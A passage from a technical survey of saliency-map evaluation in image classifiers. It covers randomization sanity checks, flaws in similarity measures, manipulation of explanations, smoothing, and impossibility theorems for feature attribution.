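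The other choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included. Parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as the layers' learned weights were replaced with random ones. The sum of all the scores also shrank towards 0, but a heatmap doesn't show this if software rescales each map to the same range.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues answered by reporting the correlation both with and without signs, but maintained that the heatmap could still mislead a person looking at it. Both sides are right, because the signed scores pass the test but the heatmap of their magnitudes fails it. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and they don't claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy. The distinction also matters when a program uses the scores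 to choose what to keep. If it keeps the fifth of an MNIST image's pixels with the largest absolute scores, it will keep roughly the digit, whatever the network has learned.

### When an untrained network highlights the right object

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a network with random weights may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to. If it does, a correct map would highlight the digit for both this network and the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that we then learn nothing about the attribution method from finding that the two networks' maps are similar. They suspect that ImageNet has the same problem, since its photographs often show one centred object.

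They describe the problem as confounding. The task $T$ determines what the trained model learns, but it also determines which images the tester uses, so it affects the maps by two routes. To isolate the effect of training on the map $S$ for an image $x$, they average over the tasks to which $x$ could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]$$

Here $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is an untrained model. The original weight test is the special case where the sum includes only ordinary tasks.

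Yona and Greenfeld then made tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from an untrained one. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with probability one half and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete. For an intact digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map differed clearly from the untrained network's. In another task, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to name.

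For the ImageNet version, they divided ten classes into two groups of five and put one small photograph from each group side by side in random order. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, for example an espresso next to a baboon. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 to about 77 per cent accuracy. Its maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for an untrained network and for one without the fine-tuning highlighted both photographs. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this test.

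These examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps look the same whatever a network has learned, but they don't show that the maps explain a choice between classes. A baboon never determines the label in the paired task, so the network can learn to suppress baboons in its convolutional layers, which Guided Backpropagation depends on. A photograph in which both objects are possible answers would be a harder test. The evidence also consists of example maps judged by eye. The revised test is easy to pass because one task with a clear difference is usually enough to make $\Lambda$ non-zero.

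Yona and Greenfeld still hold that a map used for debugging must depend on the model. But they think this requirement, properly tested, may be "too weak" to distinguish between the existing methods.

### Why noise scores well

A low similarity between two maps counts as a good result, and random noise has a low similarity to everything. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this from the formula for SSIM. For one window of two maps $A$ and $B$,

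$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance of the two maps. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The covariance appears only in the second numerator. If the averages and variances are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, SSIM is therefore lowest when the covariance is zero, and it is then at most

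$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

A slightly negative covariance can bring SSIM even closer to zero, but the difference is tiny.

Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, both maps have the same average, and $C_2$ has its usual value of 0.0009. The first fraction is then 1. Suppose also that the maps before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.8, and that we then add independent noise to each to see how much it helps.

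| Maps compared | Variance of each map | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.81 |
| With added noise | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.21 |
| Noise alone | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |

Adding noise to the maps lowers SSIM from 0.81 to 0.21, although the maps themselves depend on the model as much as before. Noise alone gets the best result. In a longer version of the same paper, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between normalized maps, so switching to those measures doesn't solve the problem.

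The gradient of a deep ReLU network fluctuates from pixel to pixel much like noise, which may be why it does so well in the weight test. Binder and colleagues regard these fluctuations as largely unrelated to the prediction. They are noise only if the map is meant to show what would happen if a region were removed. A map of local sensitivity should include them because they are real derivatives of the model, and they should change when the weights do.

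### What survives when the upper layers are random

Cascading randomization starts at the output and randomizes the lower layers last. We can write the network as $f(x) = g(\varphi(x))$, where $\varphi$ is the part that still has its learned weights and $g$ is the randomized part. If $\varphi$ doesn't depend on some pixel, the output doesn't either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score of 0 both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more similar.

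Binder and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-16. They left the layers up to layer 12 unchanged, randomized the later ones with five different seeds, and made LRP maps for photographs of a tench (a fish), a golf ball and a church. The outline of the fish and the contours of the fingers holding it stood out both before and after randomization, while the surface of a lake and grass scored low both times. Maps made directly from the activations at layer 12 already had much of this pattern.

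There is also a reason why strong features tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of units $L$ has activations at least $K$ times as large as those of another group $S$, and a unit in the next layer gets random weights with an average of zero. Given that the strong group's total contribution to that unit is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right)$$

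With groups of equal size and $K = 5$, this is about 6 per cent. The theorem covers only a single unit, so it makes it plausible that a whole map persists but doesn't prove it.

In a ResNet, information can also survive randomization through skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer in the last stage of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated with their original values, and the LRP map hardly changed. Only the share of the map that came through the randomized weights changed much, and it was smaller than the share that came through the skip connection. The model still behaved much as before, so a completely different map would have been wrong.

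The argument justifies a map that changes only partly after randomization, but it doesn't justify the results of every method that failed. Randomizing the last layer of VGG-16 doesn't change Guided Backpropagation's map at all, and the argument can't account for this because no skip connection bypasses that layer.

### Methods that fail randomization but find pixels that matter

Binder and colleagues began their investigation because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. They used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). For each map, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring small regions, one after another, with blurred copies and measured how much the predicted probability fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP, which do badly in the weight-randomization test, did substantially better here than the gradient,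 gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

They take this as a reason not to rank methods by the weight test. Occlusion has weaknesses too, as they acknowledge, but it tests the trained model that people will use, whereas randomization replaces that model with one nobody would deploy.

The two results may be compatible. Guided Backpropagation roughly reproduces the parts of an image that the early layers respond to. In a photograph of one object, covering those parts will usually hurt the prediction whatever the class is, so a map can mark important pixels without depending on the class. Yona and Greenfeld think single-object images make the weight test unfair to Guided Backpropagation, but the same images may therefore inflate its score in the occlusion test.

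*qZACH-ViT* found a similar disagreement on medical images but drew the opposite lesson. RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image many times, and a variant of attention rollout both did well in tests that perturb the input. After full randomization, however, both gave maps with a cosine similarity of nearly 1 to the originals, so the paper treats their good perturbation results with caution. But cosine similarity is a poor measure for such smooth maps, and their rankings of the patches did change, so the case against the two methods isn't strong either.

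### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the weight test. The smooth version averages each map over noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomized models, to reduce the advantage that noisy methods have in the test. Hedström, Weber and colleagues recommend 50 copies because the results changed little with more.

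Averaging made the gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation or LRP with the $z^+$ rule, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for about a tenth of the gap. Averaging also turns the plain gradient into something close to SmoothGrad, so the averaged maps are not quite those of the method that people use.

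The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins, calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises after full randomization:

$$\frac{H(\hat e) - H(e)}{H(e)}, \qquad H(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps for the trained and the randomized model, and $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. The idea is that a model without learned structure should produce a map with little structure, whose scores spread more evenly over the bins.

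Hedström and colleagues applied this version to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently the best, and Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient methods. Random scores, included as a control, ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or one version of LRP ranked below them by small margins.

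The efficient version has a serious limitation for anyone selecting pixels, because a histogram contains no positions. If the map highlights the left half of an image before randomization and the right half afterwards, with the same scores, the histogram stays the same and the result is 0, even though the two maps select completely different pixels.

To check whether the new versions are more reliable, Hedström and colleagues measured how stable each version's results are under small disturbances and how much they change under large ones. They combined the two measurements into a score with a maximum of 1. In each of 16 settings, one of the new versions scored higher than the original, often by less than the margin of error. The best score was 0.74, so none of the three versions is very reliable.

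They also tried randomizing from the input upwards, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. Accuracy fell to chance after the first randomized layer in either direction, but every method's maps changed more when the test started at the input. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected before, now changed clearly. Starting at the input means that learned features surviving in the lower layers can no longer explain why a map stays the same. It also makes the test easier to pass, because a map can change completely when the early layers are randomized and still not depend on the last layer.

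Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) address the objection that a small change in the model should cause only a small change in the map. In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, they compare how much the map changes with how much the model's function changes. A map that barely changes then fails only if the model's behaviour has changed a lot. They apply the measure to images, text and tables, and to explanations written by language models.

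### What a pass and a fail each justify

A pass shows that the map depends in some way on the randomized weights, but not that it contains any information about the prediction. A method could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and fill the map with its output. The same network would always get the same map, and any change to the weights would produce an unrelated one, so the method would pass both the weight test and the label test perfectly by rank correlation or SSIM. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Noise can also lower similarity without limit, so a lower value doesn't make one passing method better than another. Binder and colleagues would treat the result only as a pass or fail.

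Recent papers mostly use the test in this limited way, though *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists it as a measure of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* cites the criticisms and uses the test as one diagnostic among others. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM because of those criticisms and adds that sensitivity to the weights doesn't imply faithfulness. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which proposes a method for finding sufficient regions, randomizes all the weights at once. On 100 ImageNet images, the regions selected for the trained and the random model overlapped by only 4.2 per cent of their combined area. Two unrelated selections would overlap about as much if each covered 8 per cent of the image. This result rules out that the method merely detects edges, but it can't show that the selected regions are sufficient.

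Failing the test can prove more than passing it, provided that the randomization changed the model's output and the image contains something an untrained network wouldn't highlight anyway. The similarity measure also has to match how the map will be used. It should compare signed scores if the user needs the signs, or the overlap of the top pixels if a program will keep only those. If the map doesn't change under these conditions, it can't help with any task that requires information about the randomized weights. For example, Guided Backpropagation fails when the last layer of VGG-16 is randomized, so its maps can't explain the model's choice of class.

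A map that fails the test may still have other uses. Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map depending only on the network's architecture may be useful where knowing the architecture is enough, and they describe their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". A map that fails might still help a program keep the main object in a photograph and discard the background. But an edge detector might do that equally well without a model, so anyone who uses such a map should compare the two.

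## Can the map and the model's behaviour come apart?

A randomization test ruins the model, so its weights and behaviour change together. We can check more closely whether a map follows the behaviour by comparing two models that give the same answers, or two images that look alike and get the same prediction. Researchers have found many such pairs with very different maps. They have also proved that two models can react in opposite ways to a change in the input and still have identical maps.

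### Adding one function to every logit

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Suppose someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The factor $e^{g(x)}$ then cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Every probability stays the same for every image, so nobody could tell the two classifiers apart by their predictions. But the gradient map of each logit changes:

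$$\nabla (S_c + g) = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) concludes from this that a single logit and its gradient are "meaningless on their own", because $g$ could be any function.

Suppose a model classifies two-pixel images with a dog logit of $2x_1$ and a cat logit of 0, so that only $x_1$ matters. Adding $g = 5x_2$ to both logits changes the dog logit's gradient from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 5)$, which makes $x_2$ the top-ranked pixel although it has no effect on any probability. The same problem affects methods that don't use gradients. At $(1, 1)$, setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the new dog logit by 5, so occlusion also ranks $x_2$ first, as do Shapley values with a baseline of zeros. All these maps correctly describe the dog logit, but the predicted class also depends on the cat logit.

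The difference between the dog and cat logits has the gradient $(2, 0)$ both before and after the change. With more classes, one can use the logarithm of the probability:

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so $\nabla g$ cancels. But the map now mixes evidence for the dog with evidence against the cat, which is the problem that led Simonyan and colleagues to use logits. The gradient is also close to zero when the model is very confident, so Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small irregularities in the model can dominate the gradient. They add that a small, rapid oscillation in the log-probability could change its gradient drastically while hardly changing the probabilities.

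*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the argument on VGG19, a 19-layer classifier. After the model was altered in a way that left its probabilities unchanged, heatmaps made from the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the class, while heatmaps made from the probabilities stayed the same. Researchers still have not settled on which of the two to use. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods related to Grad-CAM tended to do better on probabilities and methods related to Integrated Gradients on logits.

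Ordinary training does not control $g$, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary classifiers often follow the object. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret interpret $e^{S_c(x)}$, up to a constant, as the model's estimate of how common the image $x$ is within class $c$. The gradient of the logit then shows which changes would make the image more typical of class $c$. They suggest that gradient maps look sensible when this implicit estimate happens to match the distribution of real images.

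Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Training that improved the match gave cleaner maps, and training that worsened it gave noisier ones. They also replaced the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's average colour and measured how well the ordinary model still classified the images. Gradients from the better-matched model identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary model's own gradients did, although the better-matched model was less accurate (72 against 78 per cent). A map can therefore rank pixels usefully because it reflects what the class looks like, even if it reveals little about how this model decides. The researchers don't know why ordinary training produces a good match, and they advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier.

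### Recoding the pixels

Two networks can also agree on every image but store the images differently. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits with black coded as 0 and white as 1. They then made a copy for images from which they had subtracted 1, so that black was −1 and white was 0. For a shift $m$, here −1 for every pixel, the copy compensates in the constant term $b$ of each first-layer unit:

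$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

Every unit therefore receives the same signal as before, and both networks reach 98.3 per cent accuracy. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps are identical for the two networks, but the gradient times input maps differ. If the derivative at a pixel is $v$, shifting the coding changes the score of a white pixel from $v$ to 0 and that of a black pixel from 0 to $-v$, so the nonzero scores move from the digit to the background.

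The Integrated Gradients map changes too when the baseline is all zeros, because zero means black in one coding and white in the other. The maps match if the baseline is a black image in both codings. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to all the images, again with a network that compensated for it. The pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps even with a uniformly black baseline. SmoothGrad doesn't fix this, because it responds to these changes in the same way as whichever method it averages.

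They propose a requirement called input invariance, which says that a change to the input that makes no difference to the model should make none to the map. Integrated Gradients fails because of the baseline, though. If the user adds the same pattern to the baseline, the difference $x - x'$ is unchanged and so is the map. People usually know which numbers mean black in a photograph, but they may not know what a neutral input is for sound or text, where they're also less likely to notice that something is wrong with the map.

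### Images that look the same

A map can also change a lot between two images that a person can't tell apart. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, added random noise to 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, had classified correctly. The noise moved each pixel value up or down by 8 brightness levels out of 255. On average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the pixels were scored by the gradient, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT.

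Changes designed to move the map had a much larger effect on it, but they left the predicted class the same and hardly affected the model's confidence. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a lorry to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

The random noise result is more relevant to someone who only wants to select pixels, because cameras and image compression add noise even when there is no adversary. The noise mostly changed which individual pixels ranked highest. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same. Selecting larger regions should therefore be more stable than selecting single pixels.

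Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by making the map match a chosen target. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its map looked like that of a cat photograph. They tested six methods, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, on 100 images each with VGG-16. The alterations were barely visible, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. They got similar results with three other networks, and with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

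Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the gradient map in these results correctly shows the model's sensitivity at each image, and that this sensitivity really does differ between two such similar images. But a doctor who takes the highlighted area as the reason for a diagnosis assumes that a nearly identical scan would be diagnosed for nearly the same reason, and a map of local sensitivity doesn't guarantee that.

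### Retraining a model to change its maps

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) changed the model rather than the images. They retrained three ImageNet classifiers so that the saliency maps would change while the predictions stayed accurate. Their motivating example is a developer who hides a model's use of race or sex from a regulator instead of removing it.

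The retrained models lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy, or about 1 point if the correct class only had to be among the top five guesses. The changes to the maps also appeared on images that the retraining had not used. When the retraining targeted Grad-CAM, between 67 and 99.9 per cent of 10,000 test images met the criterion for a changed map, depending on the network and the kind of change. Heo and colleagues chose these criteria themselves, so the exact percentages matter less than the general result. In VGG19 they also swapped the maps for two classes, so that the map for "African elephant" highlighted a fire engine in the same picture.

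Heo and colleagues tested on one network whether the retrained model had started to rely on different regions, which would make its new maps correct. They disturbed image regions in order of score. Disturbing the regions highlighted by the original map hurt the retrained model about as much as it hurt the original. Disturbing the regions highlighted by the new map hurt the retrained model less than disturbing random ones. By this measure, the model relied on nearly the same regions as before, and the new map was worse than chance at identifying them.

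Grad-CAM had passed the randomization tests, so passing them doesn't protect against this. If a map depends on the weights, new weights can change it. Predictions on ordinary images don't determine the gradient either. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a function's slopes perpendicular to the surface where the data lie can take any values without changing the function's values on that surface.

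### Curvature as the cause, smoothing as the reply

The images that give the model the same output form a surface. The gradient at each image is perpendicular to this surface, so if the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way without changing the output. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, has such a bend where its inputs are equal. The output is 1.001 at both $(1.001, 1)$ and $(1, 1.001)$, but the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the first point and $(0, 1)$ at the second, so all the saliency moves from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

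For a model without kinks, the change in the gradient after a small step $\delta$ is approximately $H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the output. Ghorbani and colleagues show why images are especially vulnerable, using a single non-linear function $q$ of a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. The relative change in every score is

$$\frac{q''(w \cdot x)}{q'(w \cdot x)}\; w \cdot \delta$$

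If $w$ has length 1 and spreads its weight equally over $d$ inputs, a change of $\varepsilon$ in each input can make $w \cdot \delta$ as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so $w \cdot \delta$ can be nearly 400 times the change in any one input. In this simple model, the same step would also change the prediction. In a deep network, however, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the map fastest was usually nearly perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction fastest, so the map can change while the prediction stays the same.

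Dombrowski and colleagues turn the idea into a bound. They replace each ReLU with a rounded version, called softplus, whose bend gets gentler as $\beta$ gets smaller:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at image $p$, rescaled to length 1. For two nearby images $p$ and $q$ with the same output, and provided that the gradient doesn't vanish between them,

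$$\lVert n(p) - n(q) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, q) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p, q)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, $d(p, q)$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. The bound doesn't guarantee much by itself, because two images that look alike may be far apart along a winding surface, and $C$ can be large in a deep network. In practice, it is useful for showing that a smaller $\beta$ limits how fast the map can change.

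In the small example with $\beta = 1$, the gradients at the two points become almost the same, at $(0.50025, 0.49975)$ and $(0.49975, 0.50025)$. In the experiments, lowering $\beta$ to about 1 recovered maps close to those of the unaltered images, and the prediction didn't change because only the map used the rounded network. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, but it typically needs 10 to 50 gradients per map instead of one. Someone who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, though with less success. Heo and colleagues also found SmoothGrad much harder to redirect by retraining, which lowered top-five accuracy by about 10 points.

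### What smoothing gives up

The smoothed map in the example is about $(0.5, 0.5)$, but the model's true gradient is $(1, 0)$. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study this trade-off when the training data change instead of the image. They prove an upper limit on how much a SmoothGrad map can differ between models whose training sets differ in one example, and this limit falls as the noise $\sigma$ increases. They also prove that the SmoothGrad map's distance from the unsmoothed gradient map is at most proportional to $\sigma$.

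Upper limits alone can't establish a trade-off, because the actual values may be far below them. Ye and Farnia therefore trained two ResNet-50s on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images. They took the top 500 pixels in each map and measured overlap as the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Method | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
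|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |

An overlap of 0.061 means the two gradient maps share only about 57 of their top 500 pixels, and smoothing raises this to about 109. Two random sets of 500 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would share about 5. Grad-CAM's coarse maps again have a high SSIM, but their top pixels agree only slightly better than those of the other methods. The smoothed maps moved further from the unsmoothed ones as the noise increased.

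The distance that Ye and Farnia call a loss of "fidelity" measures closeness to the unsmoothed map, which is the right standard only for someone interested in local sensitivity. In the example, removing $x_1$ from $(1.001, 1)$ lowers the output by just 0.001, because the output then depends on $x_2$. Equal scores for the two inputs are therefore a better guide to what to remove than the exact gradient. Ye and Farnia recommend staying close to the original map when debugging one model, and preferring stability when using models to learn something about the world.

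Some disagreement between models is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information. The proof relies on equally good models that rank the same features in opposite orders. A single ranking for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves those features unranked. Neighbouring pixels also carry overlapping information, which may help explain why two accurate networks share so few top pixels.

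It is also hard to decide when a map should stay the same. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier measures fail to separate a fragile model from a fragile attribution method, because they count images as similar even when the model responds to them differently. They define two inputs as similar only if the inputs are close together and have nearly the same logit for the predicted class. For each image, they train a small generator to produce such inputs, then measure how much the map changes on average.

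They tried this on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, each with a well-trained and a badly trained model (the photograph models were 84 and 57 per cent accurate). Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both models. An earlier measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained photograph model but fourth for the badly trained one. SmoothGrad came second for robustness, yet it had the lowest correlation between pixels' scores and the fall in output when those pixels were removed.

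Ranking the methods consistently is an improvement, but a robust map isn't necessarily faithful. An edge detector would score very well on robustness, since similar images have similar edges. The definition also counts the two inputs to $\max(x_1, x_2)$ as similar because they give the same output, so the gradient scores badly there for having different slopes at the two inputs, even though both slopes are correct.

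### Opposite behaviour with the same map

Many people favour Integrated Gradients and Shapley values because both are complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this property makes both methods unreliable for answering questions about what happens when a feature changes.

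With a single input, completeness leaves no freedom at all. The score has to be $f(x) - f(x')$, whatever the model does near $x$. Here are five models at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(2x,\, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(3x,\, 2 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\min(12x - 5,\, 1)$ | −5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

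Three models score 1, although near $x = 1$ one is rising, one is flat and one is falling. The three models that are flat there score 1, 0 and 6. A positive score therefore doesn't mean increasing the input would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean the output is independent of the input.

The general theorem treats the user as someone who has to decide between two claims about the model, such as "the output doesn't depend on this feature near $x$" and "the output rises with this feature near $x$". The user sees only the map, and may toss a coin if it's unclear. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the first claim when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the second claim is true. Both are worst-case values over all the models that fit the claim. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its map,

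$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the map and rejects the first claim with a fixed probability achieves equality, so using the map is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. The theorem also assumes that the baseline, which may be one input or a distribution of inputs, has some weight outside the small interval in question. Finally, it assumes that the possible models include every function that behaves as claimed inside the interval and is made of a few straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can compute such functions, but linear models can't, and these methods give the right answer for them.

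The proof generalizes the table. It uses two models, one fitting each claim, that both depend on a single feature. Linearity and completeness fix that feature's score as the model's output minus its baseline output, and give every other feature a score of 0. We can change each function outside the interval until the two scores are equal. The maps are then identical, so the user rejects the first claim with the same probability $p$ for both models. Specificity is at most $1 - p$ and sensitivity at most $p$, so their sum is at most 1.

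The theorem covers slight changes to a feature, not its removal. With one input, a complete score is the exact effect of replacing the input with its baseline value. This is no longer true when inputs interact. For example, the minimum and the product of two inputs had identical Shapley values but responded differently to removal. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the result, but the values alone can't justify that conclusion.

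The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It provably gives the right answer for a sufficiently small change, because the ratio of output change to input change approaches the derivative. Bilodeau and colleagues write as if one size of change would be small enough for a whole class of models, but the size has to depend on the model. The function $Kx^2$ has a gradient of 0 at $x = 0$ for every $K$, yet its output rises by $K\delta^2$ over a distance $\delta$, and we can make that rise as large as we like by increasing $K$. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values remain unreliable even for tiny changes, because they still depend on what the model does at a distant baseline.

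### Is it only a worst case?

One could object that the theorem depends on models built to defeat the method, while training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues reply first with an average over very simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $n \ge 2$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ the slope is $an - 1$. For a baseline that follows the distribution of a variable $X$, the score is

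$$a\,\big(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^n]\big) - \big(1 - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

Suppose $X$ averages 0, as it does for standardized data, and $\mathbb{E}[X^n]$ lies between 1/2 and 1. The slope is positive when $a$ exceeds $1/n$, but the score is positive only when $a$ exceeds $1/(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^n])$, which is more than 2. The score has the wrong sign for every $a$ between these two thresholds. That covers at least 29 per cent of the models but fewer than half, which agrees with the 25 to 50 per cent that Bilodeau and colleagues give.

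They state the result without requiring that $X$ averages 0, but it needs that condition or a similar one. With $n = 2$ and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the sign is wrong for about 31 per cent of models. With a baseline fixed at 0.8, $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ is the same, but the sign is wrong for only about 2 per cent, because the baseline is now close to the input and the score is nearly a local slope. The average-case result shows that failures can be common even among simple models, but how common they are depends heavily on the baseline.

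Experiments on trained networks answer the objection more directly. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tables of data, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three image sets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed maps for 20 test examples. One task was to say whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output, which a rejected loan applicant would want to know. The other was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. The researchers found the true answers by varying one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recording the output.

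Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs for nearby inputs) did much better on some of the tables. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

The image result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The features were ten single pixels from each image, and a small change to one pixel hardly affects a classifier. With very small changes, the computed output sometimes didn't change. Most people use a map to find important regions, and a map could do that even if it were useless for single pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, but their image experiments didn't test groups. The results for tabular data don't have this problem, and they show that complete methods can fail on networks that nobody designed to defeat them.

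Looking for better axioms may not help much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the existing axioms tend to lead to similar scores. According to Sarpong and Commey, asking which of two different maps is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is fair if the map's purpose hasn't been specified. But whether a given model's output would rise if a feature rose has a right answer, whatever the axioms.

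Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend stating the question and then testing it by changing the feature and running the model again. They prove that random queries within the range of interest can detect sensitivity to a feature without false alarms, if there is a known limit on how steep the model can be. Each further query multiplies the chance of missing an effect by a fixed factor below 1. Without a limit on steepness, the queries could always miss a narrow spike in the model's output.

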